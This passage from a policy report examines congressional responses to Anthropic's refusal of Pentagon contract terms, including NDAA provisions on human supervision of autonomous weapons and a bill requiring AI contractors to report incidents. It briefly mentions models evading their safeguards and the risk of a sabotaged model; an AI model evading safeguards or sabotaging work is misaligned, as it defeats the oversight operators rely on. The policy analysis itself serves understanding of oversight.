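The committee's draft would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what it means. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to test weapons in realistic conditions and keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

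These rules are weaker than Anthropic's limit in the most important respect, because they would let a weapon select and attack its own targets as long as a person could intervene. The committee broadly endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft would add some of the guardrails that Amodei said "don't exist today". If it became law and the Pentagon followed it, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that proper oversight was missing. The Pentagon's compliance is doubtful, since the administration proposed cutting the budget of the department's main testing office by two-thirds.

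Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, added language on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say this language would write the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 into law, effectively overriding Trump's order to revise it. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9, but Kelly voted against it, objecting to its $1.15 trillion cost and to a lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

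The draft does less about surveillance. The Arms Control Association found its protections less specific than those in rival proposals by Democratic senators. That is unfortunate, because the legal gap over purchased data remains and OpenAI's contract doesn't bind other suppliers.

None of this was final in the fall. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still a committee text. A week later, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

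*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the general frameworks that the two versions of the bill set up for supply chain risk. The fight over whether the Pentagon may designate an American company a supply chain risk for refusing a contract term has mostly taken place in the courts.

A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, addresses the Pentagon's worries more than Anthropic's. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report serious flaws or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material. Vincent reports that they would also have to disclose past cases of a model evading its safeguards. These rules would give the Pentagon a better way to detect a sabotaged model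 than blacklisting a supplier over its contract terms. But the reports would cover how companies build and protect their models, so they would not help anyone discover that an agency had used one to watch Americans.

### Whether the refusal achieved anything

The refusal did not stop any use of AI that the military is known to have wanted. US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran while the Pentagon looked for replacements, and the replacements came with looser terms on weapons. The Pentagon has also kept pursuing autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These plans make the weapons limit seem less hypothetical than Wittes thought in the spring, although the command could also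 use weapons that humans supervise closely.

There is better evidence that the refusal changed a rival's terms. OpenAI's first contract did not explicitly ban surveillance with purchased data. Amodei had named that problem in his statement of February 26, and four days later OpenAI announced language to deal with it. Critics might have found the gap without Anthropic, but they would have had much less reason to look for it, and OpenAI less reason to answer them. The Pentagon gave OpenAI wording close to the kind it had reportedly asked Anthropic to remove. The effect of the change depends on how the Pentagon reads "intentionally", and the Pentagon may have given up little if it had no plans for such surveillance. Still, the contract now has a written restriction that probably would not exist if Anthropic had signed.

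The dispute's effect on Congress is harder to separate from other causes. Members of both parties sought to ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions in 2023, long before the dispute, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dates from the same year. The war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab also drew attention to military AI. The dispute probably helped turn general concern into bills, especially on domestic surveillance, but the Senate committee weakened the surveillance provisions most.

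Anthropic's refusal also shaped the June memorandum and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which weigh against these gains because they will discourage other companies from asking for similar limits. A rule that punishes refusal does very little harm if Google and xAI were always going to accept the law as the only limit. But if some of their executives or engineers might have held out over a particular weapon in 2028, the harm could outweigh any benefit from OpenAI's two sentences.
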